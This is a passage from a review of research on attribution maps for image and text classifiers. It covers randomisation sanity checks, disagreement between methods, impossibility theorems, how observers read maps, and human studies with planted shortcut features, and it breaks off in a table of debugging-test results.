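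In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks had learned no real relationship between images and labels, and they did no better than chance on new images. Yet the Integrated Gradients map of a handwritten digit still showed the digit. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a genuine explanation.

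"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the maps that failed its tests with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness without a trained model. To explain the resemblance, the paper analyses a network with a single random filter of 3 × 3 weights. Where the filter's output is positive, it counts towards the score; where it is negative, the network sets it to zero. The derivative for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the neighbouring positions that count. In an evenly coloured area, either all nine positions count or none do, so all pixels receive the same value. At an edge, only some count, so the value changes and the edge appears in the map. The paper suggests that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but does not prove it.

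Integrated Gradients also copies the image more directly, since it multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline. If a digit's background and the baseline are both black, the background's attribution is zero whatever the network computes, and the shape of the digit remains.

An edge map looks meaningful because people recognise objects largely by their outlines. In an edge map of a bird photograph, an observer can find the beak, eye and wing, which are the parts one would expect a good classifier to use. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias here. The observer correctly recognises a beak, but the map would also show one for an untrained network.

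### The replies to the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the failures may result from the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, and most ImageNet photographs have one object in the centre. Even a random network may respond mainly to that object, so the correct maps for the trained and random networks could be similar.

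They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map was known and should differ from that of a random network. For one task, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with each object drawn from a different group. They trained a network to name the object from one group and ignore the other object. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one, so the test gives no reason to prefer either method on this task.

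Their evidence consists mainly of example maps, but it shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. That finding doesn't help much with an ordinary photograph of one centred object. If the trained and the random network give the same map for such a photograph, an observer cannot use the map to work out what the trained network learned, even if the map is correct for both.

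Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. They had noticed that relevance propagation, which several of them had helped to develop, and Guided Backpropagation did badly in that test but did better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients in an occlusion test. For the occlusion test, they blurred the most highlighted regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the network's score fell.

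The first of their two explanations is that the test favors noisy maps. SSIM depends on how the values in two maps vary together, so two maps of random noise have a similarity close to zero, which the test counts as an excellent result. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which gives them an unfair advantage.

The second is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, whether its weights are trained or random. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two equally large groups of inputs feed a unit, and the activations in one group are at least ten times as strong as those in the other. If the strong group raises the unit's output, a result proved by Binder and colleagues implies that the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of raising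 it more under random weights. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a residual network, the class scores stayed similar because connections that bypass the layer were unaffected.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the occlusion test also has weaknesses, since blurred patches produce unnatural images. They accept the principle behind the randomisation test, but recommend using it only to check whether a map responds to randomisation at all, not to judge one method better than another because its maps change more.

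*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test with eight methods and found that those that, unlike Guided Backpropagation, leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomisation. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) tries to repair the test with two new versions. One averages over samples to reduce the influence of noise, and the other drops the similarity measurements, which the paper considers biased.

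Researchers still run the randomisation test on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used it for a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them. Randomising the weights changed its patch-level maps considerably. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method whose maps can look like an edge detector's output. On 100 ImageNet images, maps from the trained and fully randomised networks had an average correlation of 0.28, and the regions above a threshold of 0.5 had an overlap of only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. These maps evidently depend on more than the image's edges, but by Binder and colleagues' argument, the low numbers do not show how faithful the maps are.

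Researchers now largely agree that an attribution map is no evidence of what a network learned if the map stays the same when the network's weights are randomized. If the map does change, that is weak evidence in favour of the attribution method, since a map of pure noise would also change.

### How often do methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, so they compared the highest-ranked features, their order and their signs.

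The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the most important features on two lists. Suppose two methods rank parts of a horse photograph as follows, with a plus for evidence in favour of "horse" and a minus for evidence against it:

- Method 1: head (+), legs (+), fence (−), rider (+)
- Method 2: head (+), rider (+), fence (+), trees (+)

| Measure | Which features count | Result |
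|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | On both lists: head, fence, rider | 3/4 |
| Rank agreement | Also in the same position: head, fence | 2/4 |
| Sign agreement | On both lists with the same sign: head, rider | 2/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same position and same sign: head | 1/4 |

The other two measures compare how the two methods rank a chosen set of features. One is the rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

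Krishna and colleagues explained an ImageNet network's predictions for 1,449 photographs. Two perturbation methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, scored whole regions, which were taken from object outlines supplied with the photographs. The two methods had a feature agreement of 0.95 and even a signed rank agreement of 0.82. Gradient methods scored single pixels and disagreed strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

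One suggestion is that disagreement depends on the size of the units that a method scores. This is plausible, but the two comparisons also involved different methods. When people have outlined a few objects in a photograph, the methods have little room to disagree, and the outlines already separate the objects that an observer might name. Two pixel-level maps can have a correlation near zero even when both scatter bright dots over the same dog. These figures do not measure how often observers would name different concepts.

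The researchers showed 25 participants from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations to see how they chose between them. The explanations were based on a table with seven features about criminal defendants, not images, so the results may not carry over to attribution maps. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7.0% of those that involved it. In 33% of cases they cited the method's theory or how recent it was, and in 32% they said that one explanation fitted their intuition better. People who choose maps by intuition will tend to find the concept they already expected.

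Krishna and colleagues also report that 12 of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work (86%) either used an arbitrary rule of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five had no solution. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that attribution methods agree more. This would spare users a difficult choice between methods, but methods can agree and still all be wrong.

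### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two popular mathematical properties of attribution methods, completeness and linearity, cannot settle which method to trust. Linearity means that if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the approach behind KernelSHAP, have both properties.

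The theorem concerns questions such as whether a model would respond if someone slightly changed the pixels of a watermark. It assumes that the pixel can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside this small range. It also assumes that this kind of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the image and another way further from it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet these conditions.

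A case with a single pixel shows the idea. Its brightness is 0.8, the baseline is 0, and three models have the following scores, with straight lines between the listed points:

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Completeness means that the pixel's attribution is the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0, which is 1 for every model. But making the pixel slightly brighter doesn't change A's score, raises B's and lowers C's. Nobody can identify the model from the attribution alone, because it is the same for all of them.

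Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models exist for any two kinds of local behaviour that a user might want to tell apart. They describe the user's decision as a test with a certain sensitivity (how reliably it detects the behaviour when it is present) and specificity (how reliably it rules it out when it is absent). In the worst case,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule that uses only the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

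Because a worst case may be rare in practice, the paper also reports experiments with ten networks trained on each of three image collections. They tested whether attribution methods could identify when changing a single pixel would raise the score, or affect it strongly. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing, as did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. People who read maps normally look at regions, and the experiments provide less evidence about regions, although the paper extends the theorem to groups of features.

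The theorem does not apply to simple models such as weighted sums, or to users who have other reliable knowledge about the model. The plain gradient still correctly answers questions about extremely small changes. One can also change the input many times and observe the output directly. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs of the model would detect an effect more than 90% of the time without any false alarms. They assume that the output never changes faster than the input, and they count an effect if a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%. DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar but smaller test by swapping laterality markers between X-rays. But a person must first decide which pixels to change, and an attribution map can suggest candidates.

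Features that usually occur together cause a separate problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally good models may rely on different features from the group, so a faithful ranking has to change from model to model.

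Pazzani and colleagues compared two bird classifiers that relied on different field marks, so even a perfect map of one network would have shown the wrong field mark for the other.

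## How does the observer shape the reading?

The attribution method determines which parts of the map are bright, but an observer must decide what they mean. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose a mathematical theory of how people do this. They assume that people expect a model to classify an image as they would themselves, and that people interpret a map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn to justify a particular answer.

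In the theory, an observer sees an image x and a map e, and guesses which label c the network gave. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, describes how the map changes the guess:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ_c′ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

The prior p(c | x) is the observer's belief before seeing the map. The term p(e | c, x) is the probability that the observer would give this map as the explanation for label c. The sum over all labels under consideration makes the beliefs add up to 1.

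Yang and colleagues calculate p(e | c, x) from s_c, the similarity between the map and the observer's own drawing for label c:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp(−λ(1 − s_c))

The similarity is 1 if the map and the drawing have the same pattern, and 0 if they don't overlap at all. A map that highlights only a bird's head has a similarity of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 to a drawing that covers the head and an equally large wing. λ sets how quickly the result falls as the map and the drawing become less alike. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who showed in 1987 that people generalise less from one thing to another as the two become less similar.

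Suppose an observer is 70% sure that the network answered A rather than B. The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the observer's drawing for A and 0.7 to the drawing for B, and λ is 5. The λ in front of the exponential cancels out because it is the same for both labels.

| Label | Prior | Similarity | exp(−5(1 − s)) | Prior × exponential | Belief after the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.24 |
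| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.223 | 0.067 | 0.76 |

The map has reduced the observer's belief in A from 0.7 to about 0.24.

Only the difference between the two similarities matters here, so if a map is equally unlike both drawings, the belief in A stays at 0.7. This would happen with a map that highlights only the copyright tag on a horse photograph, since nobody would draw a tag to justify either "horse" or "car". Although the theory is about labels rather than concepts, it suggests that a feature nobody would draw is hard to recognise from a map. Yang and colleagues did not test this inference. The formula also does not account for an observer who notices that a map is odd and looks for the reason, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tags.

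The comparison also involves only positions. If a network uses the colour of a bird's head, and the observer would have circled the head because of its shape, the map and the drawing match perfectly, so the comparison gives the observer no reason to doubt that the network used the shape.

### Testing the theory

Yang and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. They used 89 photographs, of which a residual network had classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants had to guess which of two labels the network had chosen. One was always the true label. The other was the network's answer if it had misclassified the photograph, and otherwise a label it easily confused with the true one.

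Forty-one participants saw only the photographs, and 46 also saw attribution maps. Two other groups, of 65 and 72 people, made the drawings by enclosing regions of the same photographs. One group did this for the true labels and the other for the alternatives.

Without maps, participants guessed 73% of the time that the network had chosen the true label, although it had done so for only a third of the photographs. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that people project their own judgement onto the network, but participants may simply have expected a classifier to be accurate. The two explanations are hard to separate when the images are easy for people to classify.

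The maps helped mainly where this expectation was wrong. For photographs that the network had misclassified, they raised the share of correct guesses about its answer from about 33% to 47%. In one case, participants without a map tended to think the network had answered "toaster", while the map led them to its actual answer, "quill". For photographs that the network had classified correctly, the share fell slightly, from about 86% to 83%. The effect varied a lot between images, and the maps made people's predictions worse on 33 of the 89.

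The theory's predictions for individual images had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the guesses of participants who saw the maps. This test was not preregistered. The correlation also somewhat overstates the theory's success, because the researchers took the prior from the answers of the group without maps instead of predicting it. However, the prior alone predicted the guesses significantly less well than the full formula, so the comparison with drawings does improve the predictions. The formula also did better than a version that measured similarity by adding up the differences between individual pixels.

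When drawing for the true label, participants had to enclose the object, while for the alternative label they had to enclose "the critical regions you believe the robot attended to". The drawings for the true label show where people see a toaster, but not which parts of it they consider important.

### Do people sort and name maps alike?

If observers interpret maps by what they would have drawn themselves, people with similar expectations should often agree. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) gave five people about 1,500 maps covering 12 species from a network that classified birds. One layer of the network had 4,096 features, so the researchers attached a small network that reproduced each species' score with only five features. They then made a separate map for each feature that contributed substantially to the score in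 a given photograph, rather than one map for the whole decision.

For each species, the annotators sorted the maps into groups that made sense to them and named each group. They did not know which maps belonged to the same feature, and they could leave maps unsorted. Software then compared the groups of every pair of annotators. When each group could match only one of the other annotator's groups, 78% of the maps that both had named were in matching groups. This rose to 91% when a group could match several, for example when one person's "wing" corresponded to another's "open wing" and "body".

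The names agreed less well. For the one-to-one matches, they were equivalent for 57% of the maps. They were compatible for 98% if one name only had to describe part of what the other described. This is a generous standard, since it counts "wing" as a match for "wing and eye". Agreement also varied by bird, with equivalent names for 98% of the maps for the red-winged blackbird but only 37% for the green jay.

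Nearly all of Hamidi-Haines and colleagues' example names are body parts, such as eye, throat, crown and tail. The annotators therefore agreed mainly about where the highlighting was. For the black-capped vireo, one annotator's names reduced 88% of the network's decisions to the word "eye", and the authors conclude that the network looked only at the eye area. Five people could agree on that word without knowing which property of the eye mattered.

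For most species, the annotators left 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed. They largely agreed on which ones, since usually either all five named a map or none did. Some of the unnamed maps highlighted the edge of the image or an unclear part of the background. Others made sense on their own, but there were too few similar ones to form a group. The unnamed edge and background maps fit the idea that people struggle to recognise features nobody would draw, although some of these maps may have been noise. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues suggest treating such maps as possible warnings about the classifier. A summary of only the named concepts would omit these warnings.

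### When the highlighted parts already have names

With images, it is hard to tell whether people misjudge how strongly a map highlights something or just struggle to name it. Maps over text largely remove the naming problem because each highlighted unit is already a word. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) uses such maps to study how people judge importance.

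Researchers showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from online reviews. The participants believed that a model had judged whether each review was positive or negative, and that words in deeper red had mattered more to its judgment. For each sentence, they rated how important one word was to the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers had in fact chosen the colours at random, which let them separate the effect of colour from that of other factors. They then used a statistical model of the 7,500 ratings to estimate each factor's influence.

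Colour had by far the largest effect, so people did use the maps. But other properties, which should have been irrelevant, also changed the ratings:

- Ratings rose with the length of a word up to about eight letters, then fell again. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the rise occurs because a longer word has a larger coloured box.
- Words in longer sentences received lower ratings.
- Ratings rose over the course of the session, perhaps because people were cautious with high scores until they had seen the full range of colours.
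- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning received higher ratings than neutral ones.

The last result suggests that readers partly replaced the question of what mattered to the model with the easier question of what would matter to them. Some of their comments also suggest this. One participant evidently noticed that a full stop was red but discounted the colour, rating the full stop only 3 out of 7 and explaining that it was unclear why a full stop would be important.

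In a second experiment, 25 German speakers rated words for a model that supposedly checked facts. Word length, sentence length and the order of presentation again affected their ratings. A third experiment, with 60 new participants and real Integrated Gradients scores, confirmed the effect of word length but not of sentence length. The effect of positive and negative meaning appeared only in the first experiment, although German participants also mixed their own opinions into their comments. The evidence that the size of the coloured area distorts people's judgement is therefore stronger than the evidence that their opinions do. The distortion caused by size is also easier to correct, since the effect of word length disappeared when Schuff and colleagues replaced the coloured boxes with bar charts.

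Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 people to rate the importance of words in sentences from Wikipedia. When the colours were random, a strongly coloured "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, while a strongly coloured neighbour from outside the phrase made the rated word seem less important by contrast. When the colours showed SHAP scores from a real model, neighbours still influenced the ratings, but within a phrase the effect came from the word on the right and could raise or lower the rating.

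Jacovi and colleagues suggest that people process a familiar phrase as a whole but look at unrelated words one by one. Something similar could happen with images. A bright beak might make a moderately bright eye seem important because both belong to the head, while a bright patch of sky might make the same eye seem unimportant. A large highlighted wing might also seem to matter more than a small eye of the same colour. These experiments did not use images, so both effects are guesses.

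### Colour scales and confidence

Most software lets the user choose the colours of a map. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested three colour scales with 455 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The first ran from blue through white to red, the second, Coolwarm, used softer shades of blue and red, and the third, Cividis, was designed for people with colour vision deficiency. Each participant saw 16 photographs with maps from one of three methods: relevance propagation, Grad-CAM or LIME.

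Participants judged whether the network's prediction was correct, rather than naming concepts. They were right 51.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing, yet their average confidence was 73%. If the reported figures treat "correct" as the positive answer, participants recognised only a third of the wrong predictions. All of them saw maps, so the experiment cannot show whether the maps helped or hindered them.

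The choice of colours had no significant effect on accuracy, but it did affect how the task felt to the 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, most of whom were colour-blind. They found the task more effortful and were less confident than the others, though about as accurate, so an observer's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is right. The gap in confidence was larger with cividis, a colour scale that should have helped them, than with the ordinary blue-white-red scale.

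### Expectations in debugging

People who debug a classifier usually look at many maps and can check a first impression against further images. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 machine learning practitioners do this. The participants had an hour to examine a classifier for ten bird species, which the researchers had deliberately trained on flawed data. For example, a cactus appeared in every training photograph of a gila woodpecker and in no others. An interactive tool let the participants view attribution maps and lists of the concepts that appeared in the highlighted areas.

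On average, participants found 3.5 flaws and suitable corrections. But they often overlooked species that the classifier recognised accurately, forgetting that it could reach the right answer through the wrong feature. Some also assumed that features highlighted in correctly classified photographs must be relevant to the species, and that those highlighted in misclassified photographs were irrelevant. Neither conclusion follows, since a classifier can label a woodpecker correctly because of a cactus, or rely on the right part of a bird and still confuse it with a similar species. Participants were able to reconsider when the researchers warned them about this assumption.

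Other participants formed an idea from very few images and never checked it. Checking did not always help. After viewing a few maps, one participant decided that the classifier relied too much on colour for most species. The participant then looked at photographs of other species only to confirm this idea, and did not ask which colours caused problems for which birds or whether there were other flaws. Balayn and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that supports what one already believes.

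The study reports confirmation bias for this one participant only, so it shows how the bias can happen but not how common it is. It also shows why looking at more maps may not correct a mistaken reading. Almost any photograph of a bird contains some colour in the highlighted area, so every further map seemed to support the participant's idea. It would have been more useful to look for photographs where that idea and a rival explanation predicted different answers.

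### The favourable assumption

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that clinicians face a similar problem whenever they use a heatmap. Suppose a network classifies a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia, and the map highlights part of a lung. The network may have responded to cloudiness in the lung, which would be a good reason, or to the outline of the heart, or to a texture that has more to do with how the hospital takes its X-rays than with disease. The map doesn't show which, and Ghassemi and colleagues argue that people tend to make the favourable assumption that the network used the feature they would have used themselves.

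The theory of Yang and colleagues gives a reason to expect this. A doctor asked to justify "pneumonia" would draw a region of the lung, so a map that highlights this region matches the drawing, whatever the network found there. However, Ghassemi and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment, and do not measure how often clinicians make the assumption. They conclude that current explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more transparent or trustworthy, and recommend testing medical AI systems thoroughly instead.

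HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues, writing about machine learning in healthcare, use "ersatz understanding" to mean the false impression that an explanation has made a model clearer. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

Cinà and colleagues revisited such criticisms and still concluded that healthcare needs explainable AI. They point out that the inputs in a health record already have names, which limits where the objection applies. But a clinician may still assume too readily that a model uses "glucose" for a medically sound reason.

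The favourable assumption is also less of a problem when a map contradicts what the clinician expects. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) lists surgical staples, pen marks and skin markings among the irrelevant things that heatmaps may highlight. A doctor who sees a pen mark highlighted has no favourable explanation for it and may well become suspicious. The review warns of an "illusion of interpretability", particularly when the highlighted area agrees with clinical intuition.

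This complicates the common practice of judging maps by how well they match expert knowledge. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* (2026) says explanations are most useful when they correspond to signs that specialists already know, such as irregular small blood vessels or a clear border around a lesion. It also warns that a convincing map may not be faithful to the model, and recommends comparing maps with experts' outlines and checking that the maps remain stable when the image changes slightly. Agreement with an expert's outline is good evidence that the map highlights a medically relevant place, but much weaker evidence that the network recognised the vessels there.

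### Where expertise helps

Expertise in reading maps can mean several things. Labarta and colleagues distinguish knowledge of the display, such as what red and blue stand for, from knowledge of the subject, the data and the model. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies and found only limited evidence on how the usefulness of maps depends on differences between people, including expertise. Individual studies can still suggest where each kind of knowledge matters.

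Someone who knows the subject can name details that others overlook and can tell when a feature should not be highlighted. DeGrave and colleagues needed medical knowledge to see that a highlighted diaphragm was suspicious on a COVID-19 X-ray. The practitioners in the debugging study by Balayn and colleagues knew little about birds, and several said they could not easily pick out meaningful features from the maps alone. They used written descriptions of each species and lists of concepts to work out what the classifier should have learned. But five of them spotted problems such as "cactus" and "water" in the lists, which took no special knowledge of birds because neither is part of a bird.

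In the debugging study too, participants with more experience of image models generally found more flaws, while some beginners did not know where to start. But experience also brought fixed habits. Three of the most experienced participants found fewer than two flaws because they did not think debugging should involve looking at a model's features. Most experienced participants also relied mainly on attribution maps, which they already knew, while those with less experience moved more freely between maps and lists of concepts.

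Familiarity with explanation methods does not guarantee a correct reading. In the colour-scale study, 58% of participants described their experience with explainable AI as intermediate or advanced, yet participants overall performed close to chance. They were crowd workers rating themselves, so the result may reflect inaccurate self-assessment more than how real experts perform.

Knowledge of how networks fail may be especially valuable, because it adds to the features that an observer is prepared to find. A radiologist who knows only the signs of a disease will compare a map with those signs, but one who also knows that networks can learn to recognise hospital equipment can consider that explanation too. In the study by Balayn and colleagues, a participant who worked with medical images said that models might learn from part of a pacemaker visible in an X-ray, and wanted to search for such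 background features directly instead of waiting to notice them in a map.

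## How often are people right when the answer is known?

People who read attribution maps rarely find out whether they were right, because nobody knows which features the network uses. To solve this problem, researchers plant a feature, such as a tag or a border, check that the network relies on it, and then show people the network's maps.

The observers in these experiments have one of two tasks. In a confirmation task, they know which feature to look for and decide whether the network uses it. In a discovery task, they have to notice the feature without being told what it is. For example, a radiologist who has heard that networks can rely on laterality markers and checks a new system for this flaw has a confirmation task. Finding a feature that nobody suspected the system relied on would be a discovery task.

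### Picture or caption?

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with captions. For one network, the caption always named the right class. For the others, a random word replaced it in some or all of the photographs. To find out whether each network had learned to use the picture or the caption, they tested it on photographs without captions. A fall in accuracy meant that it had been relying on the caption.

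They then recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and used maps from two of the networks, the one with only correct captions and the one with only random ones. Each worker did six tasks about a single network, one for each combination of the three classes and the two methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker looked at four photographs and their maps, rated on ten-point scales how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and gave a confidence rating.

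Workers got the right answer from the maps only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With 300 judgements, a two-percentage-point difference could easily be chance. In more than half of the conditions, workers either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or rated the wrong one higher. For example, the network trained with correct captions recognised cabs mainly by the picture, but workers thought the caption mattered more. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

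Whenever the maps from one of the two attribution methods led workers to the right answer, the maps from the other did not. Someone who had used only one method could not have known whether it was the right one for that case.

This confirmation task was difficult because every photograph contained both a picture and a caption, and workers had to judge which contributed more in total. The caption is a narrow strip and the picture fills the rest of the frame, so it is hard to weigh a few bright letters against faint colour spread over a large area. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the right answer was also only approximate. A network that can recognise a cab without a caption may still use the caption when there is one.

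### Does the border matter?

Achtibat and colleagues asked participants, again from Mechanical Turk, a simpler yes-or-no question, whether a thick black border around a photograph had affected a network's prediction. They fine-tuned two copies of an ImageNet network, one of which learned to use such a border. They then made maps from both networks for photographs that had the border, so participants couldn't tell from its presence alone whether the network had used it.

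The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five methods. Four were ordinary attribution methods, and the fifth was their own, which makes a separate map for each of the most relevant channels and adds reference images. The results for three of the methods were as follows:

| Maps | Correct when the network used the border | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-level maps | 89.1% | 72.6% |
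| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The first column is the true positive rate and the second the true negative rate. Guessing would give 50% in both. The concept-level maps were significantly better than all four ordinary methods, of which Grad-CAM was the best. People with Grad-CAM maps usually noticed when the network used the border, but when it did not, their accuracy was close to chance.

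With every method, people were better at detecting the border's influence than at ruling it out. They knew about the border in advance and saw it in every photograph, which may have inclined them to answer yes. Achtibat and colleagues themselves suggest that this knowledge could have affected the results.

Participants with Integrated Gradients maps were the most confident, at about 77%, although they did worst. Those with concept-level maps followed at about 76%. People rated the fine-grained maps from Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation as the clearest, and the concept-level maps, which were the most useful, as the least clear.

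The poor result for Integrated Gradients may be partly due to the colour of the border. With a black baseline, a black border would stay dark even in the maps of the network that used it. A white or striped border might have been easier to detect. The experiment used only one planted feature, and the team that ran it had developed the winning method, so it would be valuable for others to repeat it with different features.

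### What a positive reading is worth

A true positive rate of 89.1% sounds reassuring, but it does not give the chance that a "yes" is right. That also depends on how common the flaw is. If a share b of all networks uses the feature, then

chance that a "yes" is right = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − TNR))

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Suppose somebody checks 1,000 networks for a border shortcut, and one in ten has it. If they are as accurate as the participants in the border experiment, they will get the following results:

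| Maps | Correct "yes" (of 100 flawed networks) | False "yes" (of 900 sound networks) | Share of "yes" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-level maps | 89 | 247 | 27% |
| Grad-CAM | 75 | 427 | 15% |
| Integrated Gradients | 54 | 453 | 11% |

Before looking at any map, the person knows that each network has a 10% chance of being flawed. A positive reading from Integrated Gradients raises this to only 11%, so it adds almost no information. A positive reading from the concept-level maps nearly triples the original 10%, but almost three out of four of these readings are still wrong. Negative readings are right in 98%, 95% and 91% of cases, compared with 90% for answering "no" every time without looking.

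If half of the networks had the flaw, the shares of "yes" answers that were correct would be 76%, 61% and 52%. Experiments often use about as many flawed as sound networks, which makes "yes" answers look more reliable than they would be in a search for a rare flaw. But a real inspector can look at many images and take more time than a crowd worker. More images help less if all of a network's maps are misleading in the same way.

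Some false alarms may come from the maps themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For some networks, they added a hospital tag to every training image of one class. To test whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They classified the network as relying on the tag if more than 85% of these images switched to the tag's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

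They then used SSIM, the measure of structural similarity from the randomisation tests, to compare each network's maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Depending on the attribution method, the similarity was between 0.71 and 0.88 for the dog networks that relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for normal dog networks. With the plain gradient, the normal networks' maps were slightly closer to the ideal map (0.76) than those of the networks that relied on the tag (0.71).

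A viewer who saw the tag highlighted in such a map would have little reason to doubt that the network used it. The contrast was clearer on the hand X-rays for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, where similarity scores were 0.65 to 0.67 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.56 for normal ones. Part of the similarity may come from dark areas that the real and ideal maps share, so these scores don't measure how often a person would wrongly conclude that a network used the tag. But they suggest that asking people to be more careful would not prevent all such mistakes.

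### Finding the snow

The best-known discovery experiment had a much more encouraging result. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to separate wolves from huskies. They trained it on only 20 photographs, in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

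Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were correct. In the other two, the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students wrote whether they trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which mark the image regions that support the classifier's answer, and answered the same questions.

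Three evaluators read the responses and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background. Twelve students did so before seeing the explanations, and 25 did afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

No group saw the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again or from the hint in a repeated question. The two mistakes were also a strong clue, and almost half of the students had thought of the snow from the answers alone. Snow covers a large area, has a familiar name and is clearly not part of a wolf, and the students had learned that classifiers can rely on such things. The experiment shows that maps can lead people to an unnamed feature when conditions are this favourable.

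### Rejecting a faulty classifier

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, gave 54 people a more open task. They played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the predicted labels and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. One of the classifiers relied on image backgrounds. The median ratings for three of the five classifiers were:

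| Maps | No fault | Background shortcut | Wrong labels in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
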